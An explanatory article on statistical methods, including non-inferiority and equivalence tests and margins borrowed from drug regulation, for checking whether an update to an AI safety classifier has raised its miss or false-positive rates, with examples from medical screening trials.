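# How to test whether a change to a safety classifier has made its error rates worse

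## What are a safety classifier's error rates, and what can change them?

A safety classifier is an automated system that reads the requests people send to an AI model, or the model's answers, and flags those it classifies as harmful. AI developers run these classifiers alongside their main models to prevent misuse, such as getting help with weapons or with breaking into computers. Every classifier lets some harmful items through and stops some harmless ones. Developers often change their classifiers, and any change can affect the rates of both errors. Showing that a change has made neither rate worse is a statistical problem. Medical researchers have long worked on a similar problem, since they often have to show that a new treatment is no worse than an established one.

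According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers check every user request to two of its Claude models, along with everything else those models read, such as files and web search results. Anthropic blocks some flagged requests outright. For others it uses a fallback, meaning a less capable model answers instead of the one the user chose.

### From a score to a flag

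Most classifiers give each item a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for items that look more harmful. They then flag every item that scores at or above a threshold. In an example from *Moderation*, OpenAI's documentation for one of its classifiers, a still image from a war film scored 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the classifier flagged the image only for violence.

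Safety classifiers produce scores in different ways. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a language model that reads the item and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe", and whoever runs the system chooses the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs far less computation. It uses a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes while writing its answer. In the paper's final system, the probe scores all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% or so to a larger classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted combination of the two scores. A "classifier" may therefore be a chain of models with several thresholds, and the error rates that matter to users are those of the chain's final decision.

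### Two error rates, two test sets

Comparing each decision with the truth gives four possible outcomes, which statisticians lay out in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | The item is harmful | The item is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier flags it | True positive | False positive |
| The classifier lets it pass | False negative (a miss) | True negative |

The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the number of misses divided by the number of harmful items. The false-positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of harmless items. Recall is one minus the miss rate. Medical papers call recall "sensitivity" and one minus the false-positive rate "specificity".

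The miss rate is measured on harmful items and the false-positive rate on harmless ones, so a test needs both. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several language models on about 200 items from each of seven public safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and asked the models to flag or not flag each item. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of the harmful items, which would look excellent on a harmful-only test, but it also flagged 85% of the harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged just 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are small general-purpose models that nobody would deploy as safety classifiers without further training, but a test with only one kind of item can hide the same failure in any classifier.

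Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can't replace error rates because it can be high even when a classifier misses every harmful request. If 100 out of 1 million requests are harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

### Why flag rate and precision depend on prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful. Two popular figures depend heavily on it: the flag rate, which is the share of all items that the classifier flags, and precision, which is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Suppose a classifier has a miss rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Among the same 1 million requests, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. In the next table, only the prevalence changes.

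| Harmful requests per million | Correct flags | False flags | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.01%) | 95 | about 5,000 | 0.51% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,500 | 4,950 | 1.45% | 66% |
| 500,000 (50%) | 475,000 | 2,500 | 47.8% | 99.5% |

The top row is not an extreme case. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and compares the problem to screening for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. The bottom row roughly matches a balanced test set.

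Published tests show the same gap. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned study of a commercial text-safety service, found that the service's social-engineering detector had 95.7% precision on a balanced set of synthetic English messages. At a prevalence of 1%, and with the pessimistic end of both error estimates, its precision could be as low as 8.3%. *Baszta* (2026), a study of Polish-language classifiers, cites a detector with 11.4% precision on real user traffic, and explains that broad detectors like this one score well on test sets where 44% or even all of the items are harmful. Developers rarely know the true prevalence, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences.

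Another weakness of the flag rate is that, when harm is rare, it barely changes if the classifier misses more harmful requests. In the top row of the table, a new version that caught none of the 100 harmful requests would lower the flag rate only from 0.51% to 0.50%. A low flag rate on live traffic is still good evidence of a low false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of live queries. Nearly all live queries are presumably harmless, so the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%, but the figure is almost no evidence of how many harmful queries the system missed.

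### What can change the error rates

Retraining is the most obvious cause. New training examples can move the scores of all kinds of items, including ones the developer never meant to affect. Rewriting the classifier's rules usually leads to retraining too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that define permitted and restricted content, which the developer uses to produce labelled training data. When the rules change, the developer produces new data and trains a new classifier on it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one recent update made this way. New rules can also change what counts as harmful, in which case the labels on old test items may no longer be right.

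Some changes are made for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A developer may switch to a model that costs less to run; in one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, the first-stage classifier was about a third the size of the second. An outside supplier may also upgrade the model behind a service. OpenAI warns users of its moderation service that, because of such upgrades, they may need to recalibrate rules based on its scores over time. Tuzhykov saw new releases of the service under test almost daily.

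A change can raise a classifier's overall accuracy and still lower its recall when few false positives are allowed. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared classifiers that reason in writing before their verdict with the same classifiers answering directly. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but with the threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless items, it lowered one safety classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) points to a likely reason. In the reasoning guard it examined, 99.8% of scores were zero or one, which leaves almost no intermediate scores for a threshold to separate.

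The simplest change is to move the threshold. The table shows invented scores for 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless items. In each row, the last two columns give the error rates if the threshold is set at the bottom of that row's score band.

| Score band | Harmful items | Harmless items | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 2 | 900 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3 | 70 | 2% | 10% |
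| 0.4 to 0.6 | 5 | 20 | 5% | 3% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 15 | 8 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 75 | 2 | 25% | 0.2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the false-positive rate from 3% to 1% but increases the miss rate from 5% to 10%, even though the model's ability to tell harmful from harmless content is unchanged.

Where to set the threshold depends on which error is worse. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two rules. One picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.4 among those in the table. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that none in the observed data is missed, though new harmful items may score lower. Avoiding the last few misses can greatly reduce specificity. In prostate screening figures from *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a lower cut-off for biopsy raised sensitivity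 from 98% to 99.6% but cut specificity from 16% to 3%. Some AI developers accept lower specificity on purpose, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls its deliberately strict setting a "safety margin".

### Why the threshold must stay fixed

For a comparison, a "version" has to mean a model together with its threshold. Keeping the same threshold is not enough when a model is retrained, because a score of 0.5 from the new model may give a quite different balance of errors. The developer can choose the new threshold on separate data. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The developer should then freeze the threshold before running either version on the test items.

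Choosing a classifier's threshold after seeing the test results makes its error rates look lower than they are, because the threshold that does best on one set of items does so partly by chance. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this bias for a depression questionnaire. Picking the best cut-off on the same patients used to test it overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points with 100 patients and by 1.8 points with 1,000. A cut-off fixed in advance gave accurate estimates on average. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a reporting guideline for dental diagnosis, recommends that researchers report which cut-offs they set beforehand and which they found by exploring the data.

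### Sampling error and the language of tests

Even with everything else fixed, a different sample of test items would give different measured error rates. Suppose a classifier misses 4% of all the harmful requests it will receive, and its developer tests it on 1,000 of them. The expected number of misses is 40, but about 95% of such samples would give between about 28 and 52. This variation is called sampling error. Its usual measure is the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an error rate p and n independent items. Here the standard error is 0.62 percentage points, and testing four times as many items would halve it.

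(There can be some noise in the classifier as well. Tuzhykov sent the same 2,332 messages through the service three times, and 3.2% of them received a different decision in at least one run.)

The developer sees only the 40 misses and must estimate the true rate from them. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here it is 4.0% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 2.8% to 5.2%. A developer who worries only that the rate might be too high can instead use a one-sided upper bound of 4.0% plus 1.645 standard errors, or about 5.0%. The true rate lies below such a bound in 95% of repeated samples.

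This formula fails when counts are close to zero. In three categories, the service that Tuzhykov tested flagged none of a little over 100 harmless English messages. The formula would put the standard error at zero, wrongly implying that the false-positive rate is known exactly. Tuzhykov instead used Wilson intervals, which are more reliable for small counts, and these extended up to a false-positive rate of 3.2%.

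In a hypothesis test, the developer tries to reject a claim called the null hypothesis. To show that the miss rate is below 6%, for example, the developer tries to reject the null hypothesis that it is 6% or more. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the one observed, if the null hypothesis were true. If a sample of 1,000 contains 40 misses, the p-value is about 0.003, because a true miss rate of exactly 6% would produce 40 or fewer misses only about 0.3% of the time. With a 5% error level, the developer rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less, so the chance of rejecting it when it is true is at most 5%. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

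Power is the probability that the test passes a classifier that is good enough. In this example, the test rejects the null hypothesis if there are 47 misses or fewer. A classifier with a true miss rate of 4% will pass about 88% of the time, but one with a rate of 5% will pass only about 37%, even though 5% is also below 6%.

### An invented update

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer has rewritten a classifier's rules and retrained it, mainly so that it flags fewer harmless requests. The developer fixes the threshold for each version before running both on the same test items.

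| Test set | Error | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 harmful items | Missed | 100 (5.0%) | 104 (5.2%) |
| 20,000 harmless items | Flagged | 100 (0.50%) | 60 (0.30%) |

Let d be the new version's error rate minus the old version's, so a positive d means the new version is worse. The observed d is +0.2 percentage points for misses and −0.20 points for false positives. If these were the true differences, then in traffic with 100 harmful requests per million, the update would remove about 2,000 false flags per million requests and let through one more harmful request per 5 million.

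That might be a good trade, but the developer should be a little suspicious, because raising the old version's threshold would also produce fewer false flags and slightly more misses. The four extra misses could be due to a worse classifier or to the particular 2,000 items in the test.

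## Why does "no significant difference" not show that nothing got worse?

An ordinary significance test seems the natural way to find out whether the four extra misses were chance. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the developer ran the two versions on separate samples of 2,000 harmful items each. (In the example both versions ran on the same items, which usually allows a more precise comparison. A later section does that calculation.) The standard error of d is then

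√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the measured miss rates of the old and new versions, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of items. Here it comes to 0.696 percentage points, or about 0.70. The observed rise was 0.2 points, less than a third of one standard error. If the two versions had identical miss rates, a gap at least that big would appear in about 77% of such tests, so the p-value is 0.77.

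The developer could truthfully report "no significant difference in the miss rate", but the result wouldn't be very surprising even if the new version were a full point worse. If the true d were 1 point, about one test in eight would measure a rise of 0.2 points or less. A full point matters because raising the miss rate from 5% to 6% lets a fifth more harmful requests through.

Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, that a p-value above 0.05 shows only that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect. The study may have had too little power to detect one. Researchers often mistake such a result for evidence of no effect. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

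More data doesn't fully solve the problem, because no sample can show that d is exactly zero. A large enough sample can rule out any worsening big enough to matter, but someone first has to decide the smallest worsening that matters, which is called the margin, M. The example uses a margin of 1 percentage point for misses, for illustration.

### Changing the null hypothesis

Each claim that a developer might want to make has its own null hypothesis.

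| Claim | Null hypothesis, which the developer tries to reject | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Some difference | d = 0 | The versions differ |
| Superiority | d ≥ 0 | d < 0: the new version is better |
| Non-inferiority | d ≥ M | d < M: the new version is not worse by as much as the margin |
| Equivalence | d ≤ −M or d ≥ M | −M < d < M: any difference is smaller than the margin |

A test for a difference takes "no difference" as its null hypothesis. The developer hopes for that answer, and it stands unless somebody collects enough evidence against it. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the update did unacceptable harm, so the developer needs evidence to reject it, and a small or noisy test won't provide that evidence.

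To run the non-inferiority test, the developer compares the one-sided 95% upper bound for d with the margin. The bound is 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.696 = 1.34 points. That is more than 1 point, so the new version fails. (The p-value is 0.125, the same one in eight as before.)

Failing the test does not show that the new version is worse by a point or more, because the data are also consistent with an improvement of nearly a point. Even a tie would have failed. With samples this small, the new version would have had to miss 97 items or fewer, against the old version's 100, to bring the upper bound below 1 point.

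The result for false positives is much clearer. With 20,000 harmless items per version, the standard error is only 0.063 points, and the upper bound for d is −0.20 + 1.645 × 0.063 = −0.10 points. The whole plausible range is below zero, which is evidence of superiority. The update therefore reduced false positives, as the developer intended, but it may also have raised the false negative rate.

### Two one-sided tests

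Non-inferiority is usually enough for a safety classifier, since a lower error rate is normally welcome. Equivalence is the right claim when a large change in either direction would be a bad sign. For example, a developer who moves a classifier to different hardware expects the same decisions as before, so a sharp fall in the false-positive rate might mean that something had broken.

The standard method for showing it comes from drug regulation. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, written at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), discussed how to show that two formulations of a drug deliver about the same amount to the bloodstream. In terms of d, the procedure is:

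1. Test the null hypothesis d ≤ −M at the 5% level.
2. Test the null hypothesis d ≥ M at the 5% level.
3. Conclude equivalence only if both tests reject.

Running two tests does not double the risk of error, because the true d can't be both below −M and above M. At most one of the two null hypotheses is therefore true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%.

The procedure shows equivalence exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −M and M. Each one-sided test corresponds to one end of the interval, with 5% beyond each end. For the misses in the example, the interval runs from −0.94 to 1.34 points. The test against −1 rejects, with a p-value of 0.04, but the test against +1 does not, so the developer can't claim equivalence.

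Lakens describes a case where the procedure succeeds. A psychology study had reported that people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgments. A replication with 184 participants found average judgments of 5.25 without organic food and 5.22 with it, on a seven-point scale. The replicators set the limits at ±0.384 scale points, an effect the original study would have had only a 33% chance of detecting. The two tests gave p-values of 0.001 and 0.004, so the data ruled out effects of that size in both directions. The lack of a significant difference alone could not have shown this.

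Schuirmann argued against a common shortcut, in which analysts tested for a difference at the 5% level and, if they found none, checked that the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the limit. A developer could easily take the same shortcut and be reassured by "no significant rise in misses, in a test with 80% power".

Treating "no significant difference" as proof that nothing got worse can fail a study for being more precise. In Schuirmann's example, a difference within ±20 units is acceptable. A study that finds a difference of 10 units with a standard error of 6 passes because the difference is not significant, but one that finds the same difference with a standard error of 2 fails because the difference is now significant. The second study is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20. Two one-sided tests would fail the first study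 and pass the second.

The shortcut also didn't have the error rate its users expected, which was 5% for some and 20% for others. Schuirmann calculated that the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence varied with the study's precision and could reach 6.0% in a study with 12 people and 9.6% in a larger one.

### Why drug trials usually use 2.5%

Drug regulators usually want a stricter level than 5%. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) compares the margin with the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which amounts to a one-sided test at 2.5%. This follows the custom in superiority trials, where a two-sided test at 5% leaves a 2.5% chance of declaring a drug better when it is no better. Using the same interval for non-inferiority keeps the risk of a wrong approval the same. FDA also warns that a false finding of non-inferiority could put an ineffective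 drug on the market.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses the 95% interval for superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence, so one interval can be used to assess all three claims.

For the classifier, moving to the 2.5% level would raise the upper bound from 1.34 to 1.56 points. A developer whose classifier guards against severe misuse has good reason to use the stricter level, but passing at that level takes more test items. Either level is defensible if the developer chooses it before seeing the results.

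### What each interval position means

The drawing shows seven possible 90% intervals for d, with a margin of 1 point. The dotted lines mark −1, 0 and +1, and worse results are further to the right.

```
            -1         0        +1
A      [-----------]   :         :
B        [-------------------]   :
C            :   [----------]    :
D            :         :[-------]:
E            :[---------------------]
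F            :         :  [-------------]
G            :         :         : [------]
```

| | Interval for d, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.6 to −0.4 | Superior, and so also non-inferior |
| B | −1.4 to 0.6 | Non-inferior, but not shown to be superior or equivalent |
| C | −0.6 to 0.5 | Equivalent, and so also non-inferior |
| D | 0.1 to 0.9 | Worse, but by less than the margin: non-inferior and equivalent |
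| E | −0.9 to 1.3 | Inconclusive |
| F | 0.3 to 1.7 | Worse, possibly by more than the margin: non-inferiority not shown |
| G | 1.2 to 1.9 | Worse by more than the margin |

E is the running example. The intervals for B, C and E all contain zero, so a test for a significant difference gives the same result for each. Of the three, only B and C rule out a worsening of a point or more.

FDA includes the same case as D in its own list of possible results, though it looks like a contradiction. It tends to occur in large tests. If the developer had tested each version on 20,000 harmful items and found miss rates of 5.0% and 5.5%, the interval for the difference would run from 0.13 to 0.87 percentage points. The new version would almost certainly be worse but would still pass, as a margin is meant to allow. If the developer would hesitate to release an update in position D, the margin was probably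 too wide.

### Three release rules

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares three rules for deciding whether to replace a model. Its scores are higher for better models, so a harmful update has a negative difference. The table restates the rules in terms of d, where s is the standard error, and applies them to the misses in the example.

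| Rule | Release if | With a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | observed d ≤ M | 0.2 is within the margin: release |
| No detected harm | observed d − 1.645s ≤ M | −0.94 is within the margin: release |
| Non-inferiority | observed d + 1.645s ≤ M | 1.34 exceeds the margin: keep the old version |

Releasing whenever there is "no significant increase" is the no-detected-harm rule with a margin of zero.

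Zhang and colleagues calculate the probability that a developer releases a harmful update, assuming the measured difference follows a normal distribution. The true worsening is 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. If the score were recall, that would be a loss of 20 percentage points where the developer had meant to allow at most 5. The probability of release is 0.558 under the no-detected-harm rule and 0.00083 under the non-inferiority rule. The same calculation for the point-estimate rule gives about 0.067.

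The cut-offs explain the gap. The no-detected-harm rule blocks the update only if the measured worsening exceeds 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.10, or about 0.21. The true worsening is 0.20, so more than half of all tests come out below the cut-off. To pass under the non-inferiority rule, the new version would have to measure at least 0.11 better than the old one, which hardly ever happens when it is actually 0.20 worse.

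A standard error of 0.10 is large. A developer would get about that from 40 harmful items per version if recall fell from 80% to 60%. A large standard error makes the no-detected-harm rule easy to pass, because the cut-off for detecting harm is M + 1.645s. With less data, s grows and the cut-off rises.

The next table shows this for an invented update that raises the miss rate from 5% to 7%, again with a margin of 1 point. The last three columns give the probability of release under each rule, calculated with the same normal model.

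| Harmful items per version | Standard error, in points | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.50 | 25% | 84% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | 9% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.38 | 0.4% | 15% | under 0.01% |

The no-detected-harm rule gives a developer who wants to ship an incentive to test on as few items as possible. Requiring a higher confidence level makes releasing a harmful update more likely, because the evidence of harm then has to be stronger. In Zhang and colleagues' example, replacing 95% confidence with 99% would raise the probability of releasing the harmful update from 0.558 to about 0.80.

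The rule is wrong for deciding on a release, but it may suit an alarm on a classifier that is already running. It limits false alarms about good models, which is useful when someone wants to hear only about clear problems.

The non-inferiority rule has a drawback too, because developers who follow it will sometimes hold back good updates. With 2,000 harmful items per version, an update that left the miss rate at exactly 5% would pass only about 42% of the time. With more data or a more precise comparison, this would happen less often.

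### Why the margin comes before the test

Suppose the developer sees the upper bound of 1.34 points and decides that a rise of 1.5 points was acceptable all along. The new version passes, but it could not have failed, because the developer would have chosen a margin of 2.5 points if the bound had been 2.4. A developer who chooses margins this way will accept every update, including harmful ones, so the 5% error level no longer limits the chance of accepting a harmful update.

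When a trial fails to show that a drug is better than an existing one, the drug company may be similarly tempted to claim non-inferiority instead. EMA's draft calls such a change "rarely acceptable", partly because the company will probably not have set a suitable margin in advance, and a margin set afterwards may depend on the data.

Developers also need to fix the error level in advance, for the same reason. With a margin of 1.5 points, the change passes at the 5% level, where the bound is 1.34, but fails at the 2.5% level, where the bound is 1.56. A developer who could choose between these levels after seeing the results could decide whether the change passes. EMA's draft also asks companies to specify in advance how they will calculate the confidence interval.

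The developer can still use data to choose a margin, as long as it isn't the data used in the final test. In Zhang and colleagues' approach, developers set their tolerances on development data and then run the final test on fresh items. A dated, written plan would let outsiders check whether the margin was chosen before the test was run.

The confidence bound is still worth publishing after a failed test. "With 95% confidence, the miss rate rose by less than 1.34 points" is valid whatever the margin was, and readers can compare the bound with the increase they consider acceptable.

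### Claiming an improvement as well

A new version that passes the non-inferiority test may also be better than the old one. EMA's draft treats a superiority test at that point as the same test with the margin reduced to zero. It allows a claim of superiority if the company planned it in advance and controlled the overall error rate.

For a single error rate, the developer can use the same interval to test both whether d is below M and whether it is below zero (superiority), and the chance of making any false claim stays at or below 5%. If the true d is at or above M, both claims are false, but the upper bound can only be below zero if it is also below M, so testing for superiority adds no further chance of a false claim. If the true d is between zero and M, only the superiority claim is false, and the chance of making it is again at most 5%.

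A developer who wants to make claims about both of a classifier's error rates might plan to test the misses for non-inferiority first and, only if that succeeds, test the false positives for superiority. This order keeps the chance of any false claim at 5%. In the running example, the misses fail the first test, so the developer would have to stop there. The report would still give the fall in false positives as an estimate with its interval, but under the plan it would not count as a confirmed claim, even though its p-value is about 0.001.

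### The Bayesian alternative

The 5% error level limits how often an update that is worse by more than the margin will pass the test. Zhang and colleagues stress that it is not the probability that a particular model is unsafe, nor the share of released models that are. If a developer proposed 100 updates and every one was worse by more than the margin, up to about five would pass on average, and all of the released updates would be harmful.

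Most people deciding on a release would rather know the probability that the new version is acceptable, which a Bayesian analysis provides. The developer starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what was known about d before the test, and updates it with the test results. The resulting posterior distribution gives the probability that d is below the margin.

With a flat prior, which treats all possible miss rates as equally likely beforehand, the running example gives an 87% probability that the miss rate fell or rose by less than 1 point, and a 61% probability that it rose. A developer who had decided to release only if the first probability was at least 95% would keep the old version, as in the non-inferiority test.

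The decision can change with the prior. Suppose the developer argues from experience that updates rarely move the miss rate much, and uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The probability that d is below 1 point is now 99%, and the new version passes. But under this prior, that probability was already 98% before the developer tested anything. An outsider who doubts the prior has little reason to accept the result, so a developer who reports a posterior probability should also report the prior and show the result under a more sceptical one.

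Lakens also mentions the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and suggests reporting Bayesian results alongside the ordinary tests because they answer different questions. For the misses in the example, the developer could compare "no change at all" with "a change drawn from the normal prior above". The Bayes factor is about 1.2 in favour of no change, which is almost no evidence either way.

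## How do drug trials and medical screening set their margins?

The 1-point margin in the running example was only for illustration. A developer needs a reason for choosing 1 point rather than half a point or 3. Drug regulators have the most developed method. They estimate how much good the old treatment does, then decide how much of that benefit it would be acceptable to lose. Researchers who test AI in breast screening have justified their margins more loosely, citing, for example, how much radiologists differ from one another and how much work the AI saves.

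### From the old drug's effect to a margin

Companies usually run non-inferiority trials because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. If an existing drug prevents deaths from heart attacks, researchers can't withhold it from half the participants to test a new one. They compare the new drug with the old one instead, and the regulator has to infer whether the new drug would have beaten a placebo.

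FDA's 2016 guidance uses two margins for this. M1 is the whole effect of the old drug over a placebo, estimated cautiously from earlier trials. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable. The method has four steps:

1. Pool the earlier trials that compared the old drug with a placebo, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for its effect.
2. Take the end of that interval nearest zero as M1.
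3. Decide how much of M1 the new drug must keep. The rest is M2.
4. Run the new trial, and check that the upper bound for the new drug's disadvantage is below M2.

FDA illustrates the method with reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, which researchers compared with an older drug called streptokinase. In earlier trials, streptokinase had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. The lower bound on that reduction was 2.1 points, which became M1. A clinical decision that a new drug of this kind should keep at least half of the benefit set M2 at 1.05 points. Using a one-sided 95% bound, the trial ruled out a death rate 1.05 points higher than streptokinase's, and FDA approved reteplase.

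Compared with a placebo, streptokinase saved at least 21 lives per 1,000 patients. Reteplase saved at most 10.5 fewer than streptokinase, so it must save at least 10.5 per 1,000 compared with a placebo. The next table shows how FDA's approach would treat some invented results.

| Upper bound for the rise in deaths | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.8 points | Below M2: the new drug keeps at least half of the benefit |
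| 1.1 points | Slightly above M2: a matter for clinical judgment |
| 1.8 points | Between M2 and M1: better than a placebo, but perhaps not by enough |
| 2.5 points | Above M1: no evidence that the new drug works |

The FDA is stricter about M1 than about M2, because a drug that fails on M1 may have no effect. It accepts a larger M2 if the new drug has another important advantage, such as better safety, but M2 can never exceed M1.

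The usual method is stricter than it looks because it takes the cautious end of two intervals in a row. If 2.1 was the end of an ordinary 95% interval, the standard error of streptokinase's effect was about 0.26 points. Suppose the new trial has a standard error of 0.5. The new drug's measured death rate could then be at most 1.12 points above the old drug's for the trial to show any benefit over a placebo. FDA also accepts a "synthesis" method, which treats all the data as if they came from one trial. This method combines the two standard errors as √(0.26² + 0.5²), or 0.56, instead of adding them, so the new drug could measure up to 1.50 points worse. FDA regards the extra strictness of the usual method as some protection in case the old drug's effect has changed.

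M1 also depends on which earlier trials the company includes. Leaving out a trial in which the old drug failed would make M1 too large. With only one earlier trial, nobody can tell how much the effect varies between trials, so FDA suggests a 99% interval as a cautious option.

Two international guidelines, ICH E9 and E10, contain the same two limits in less detail. E9 defines the margin as the largest clinically acceptable difference. E10 adds that the margin can't be larger than the smallest effect the old drug would reliably have compared with a placebo.

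For a safety classifier, the equivalent of a placebo is no classifier. The old version in the running example catches 95% of harmful items, so a rule of "keep half the effect" would let the miss rate rise from 5% to 52.5%. A developer can still decide what fraction of the effect is acceptable to lose, but it would have to be far smaller than half, and the developer can't get the figure from drug trials.

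### Constancy and assay sensitivity

The argument about reteplase assumes that streptokinase worked as well in the new trial as it had in the earlier ones. FDA calls this the constancy assumption, and researchers can't check it in a trial without a placebo group. Suppose other treatments had improved so much that streptokinase now lowered the death rate by only 1 percentage point. A drug that did nothing would then be 1 point worse than streptokinase, which is within the margin of 1.05 points.

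This is a real concern with ACE inhibitors, a class of heart-failure drugs. Several trials showed that they reduce deaths, but doctors have since added beta blockers and spironolactone to the standard treatment. The FDA says nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still have the same effect in patients who also take those drugs.

Whether a drug's effect stays constant across trials can also depend on whether researchers express it as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of deaths. It lowers the death rate by 3 percentage points where 12% of untreated patients die, but by only 1 point where 4% die. A margin of 1.5 points would be half of the effect in the first population and larger than the whole effect in the second. In the FDA's experience, ratios tend to be more stable than differences when the background rate changes.

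A trial also needs assay sensitivity, which is the ability to detect a difference of a given size if there is one. A trial without it will pass a bad treatment. The FDA has warned in its regulations since 1985 that similar results may mean either that both drugs worked or that neither did. In depression, insomnia and pain, even well-designed trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. The largest placebo-controlled trial of aspirin after heart attacks found no effect, although the other trials all favoured aspirin.

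A carelessly run trial can lose its assay sensitivity. Suppose a new drug is truly 2 points worse than the old one, but half the patients in each group never take their pills. The measured difference will be about 1 point, and a large enough trial will show non-inferiority with a margin of 1.05 points. In a superiority trial, the same carelessness would make success less likely. Researchers commonly analyse patients in their assigned groups, whether or not they took the treatment, which is therefore cautious in a superiority trial but not necessarily in a non-inferiority trial.

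The same thing can happen in a classifier test. If all the harmful items are so blatant that almost any classifier would catch them, a much worse new version will have nearly the same miss rate as the old one. Running a bad classifier on test items hurts nobody, so developers can do a check that doctors often can't. They can include a deliberately weakened classifier, such as the old version with a much higher threshold, and confirm that it fails. If it passes, the test could not have caught a bad update either.

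### Two Swedish trials of AI in breast screening

Breast screening resembles a safety classifier more closely than a drug does. Few of the women screened have cancer, and radiologists can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and two large trials tested whether AI could take over part of that work.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which included 55,581 women in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI system each read every woman's mammogram without seeing the others' assessments. If any of them found something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to call the woman back. The researchers fixed the AI's threshold before the first woman took part. Because every reader saw the same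 mammograms, the researchers could calculate how many cancers each combination of readers would have found.

The margin was a 15% relative reduction in the number of cancers found, tested at the one-sided 2.5% level. The researchers justified it by citing an earlier finding that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. Radiologists and statisticians agreed on the figure at a meeting.

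The argument is that women already accept such differences, since they don't choose their radiologist. But those differences are between individual radiologists, while the trial compared pairs, and a second reader catches some of what the first one misses. Suppose a good radiologist finds 80% of cancers and a weaker one finds 68%, which is 15% fewer. If readers missed cancers independently, two good readers would find 96% between them, and a good and a weak reader would find 93.6%, which is 2.5% fewer. Readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so the real gap between pairs is probably larger, but it would still be smaller than 15%.

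*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, for higher-risk images, the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which is a good indicator of what screening misses. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

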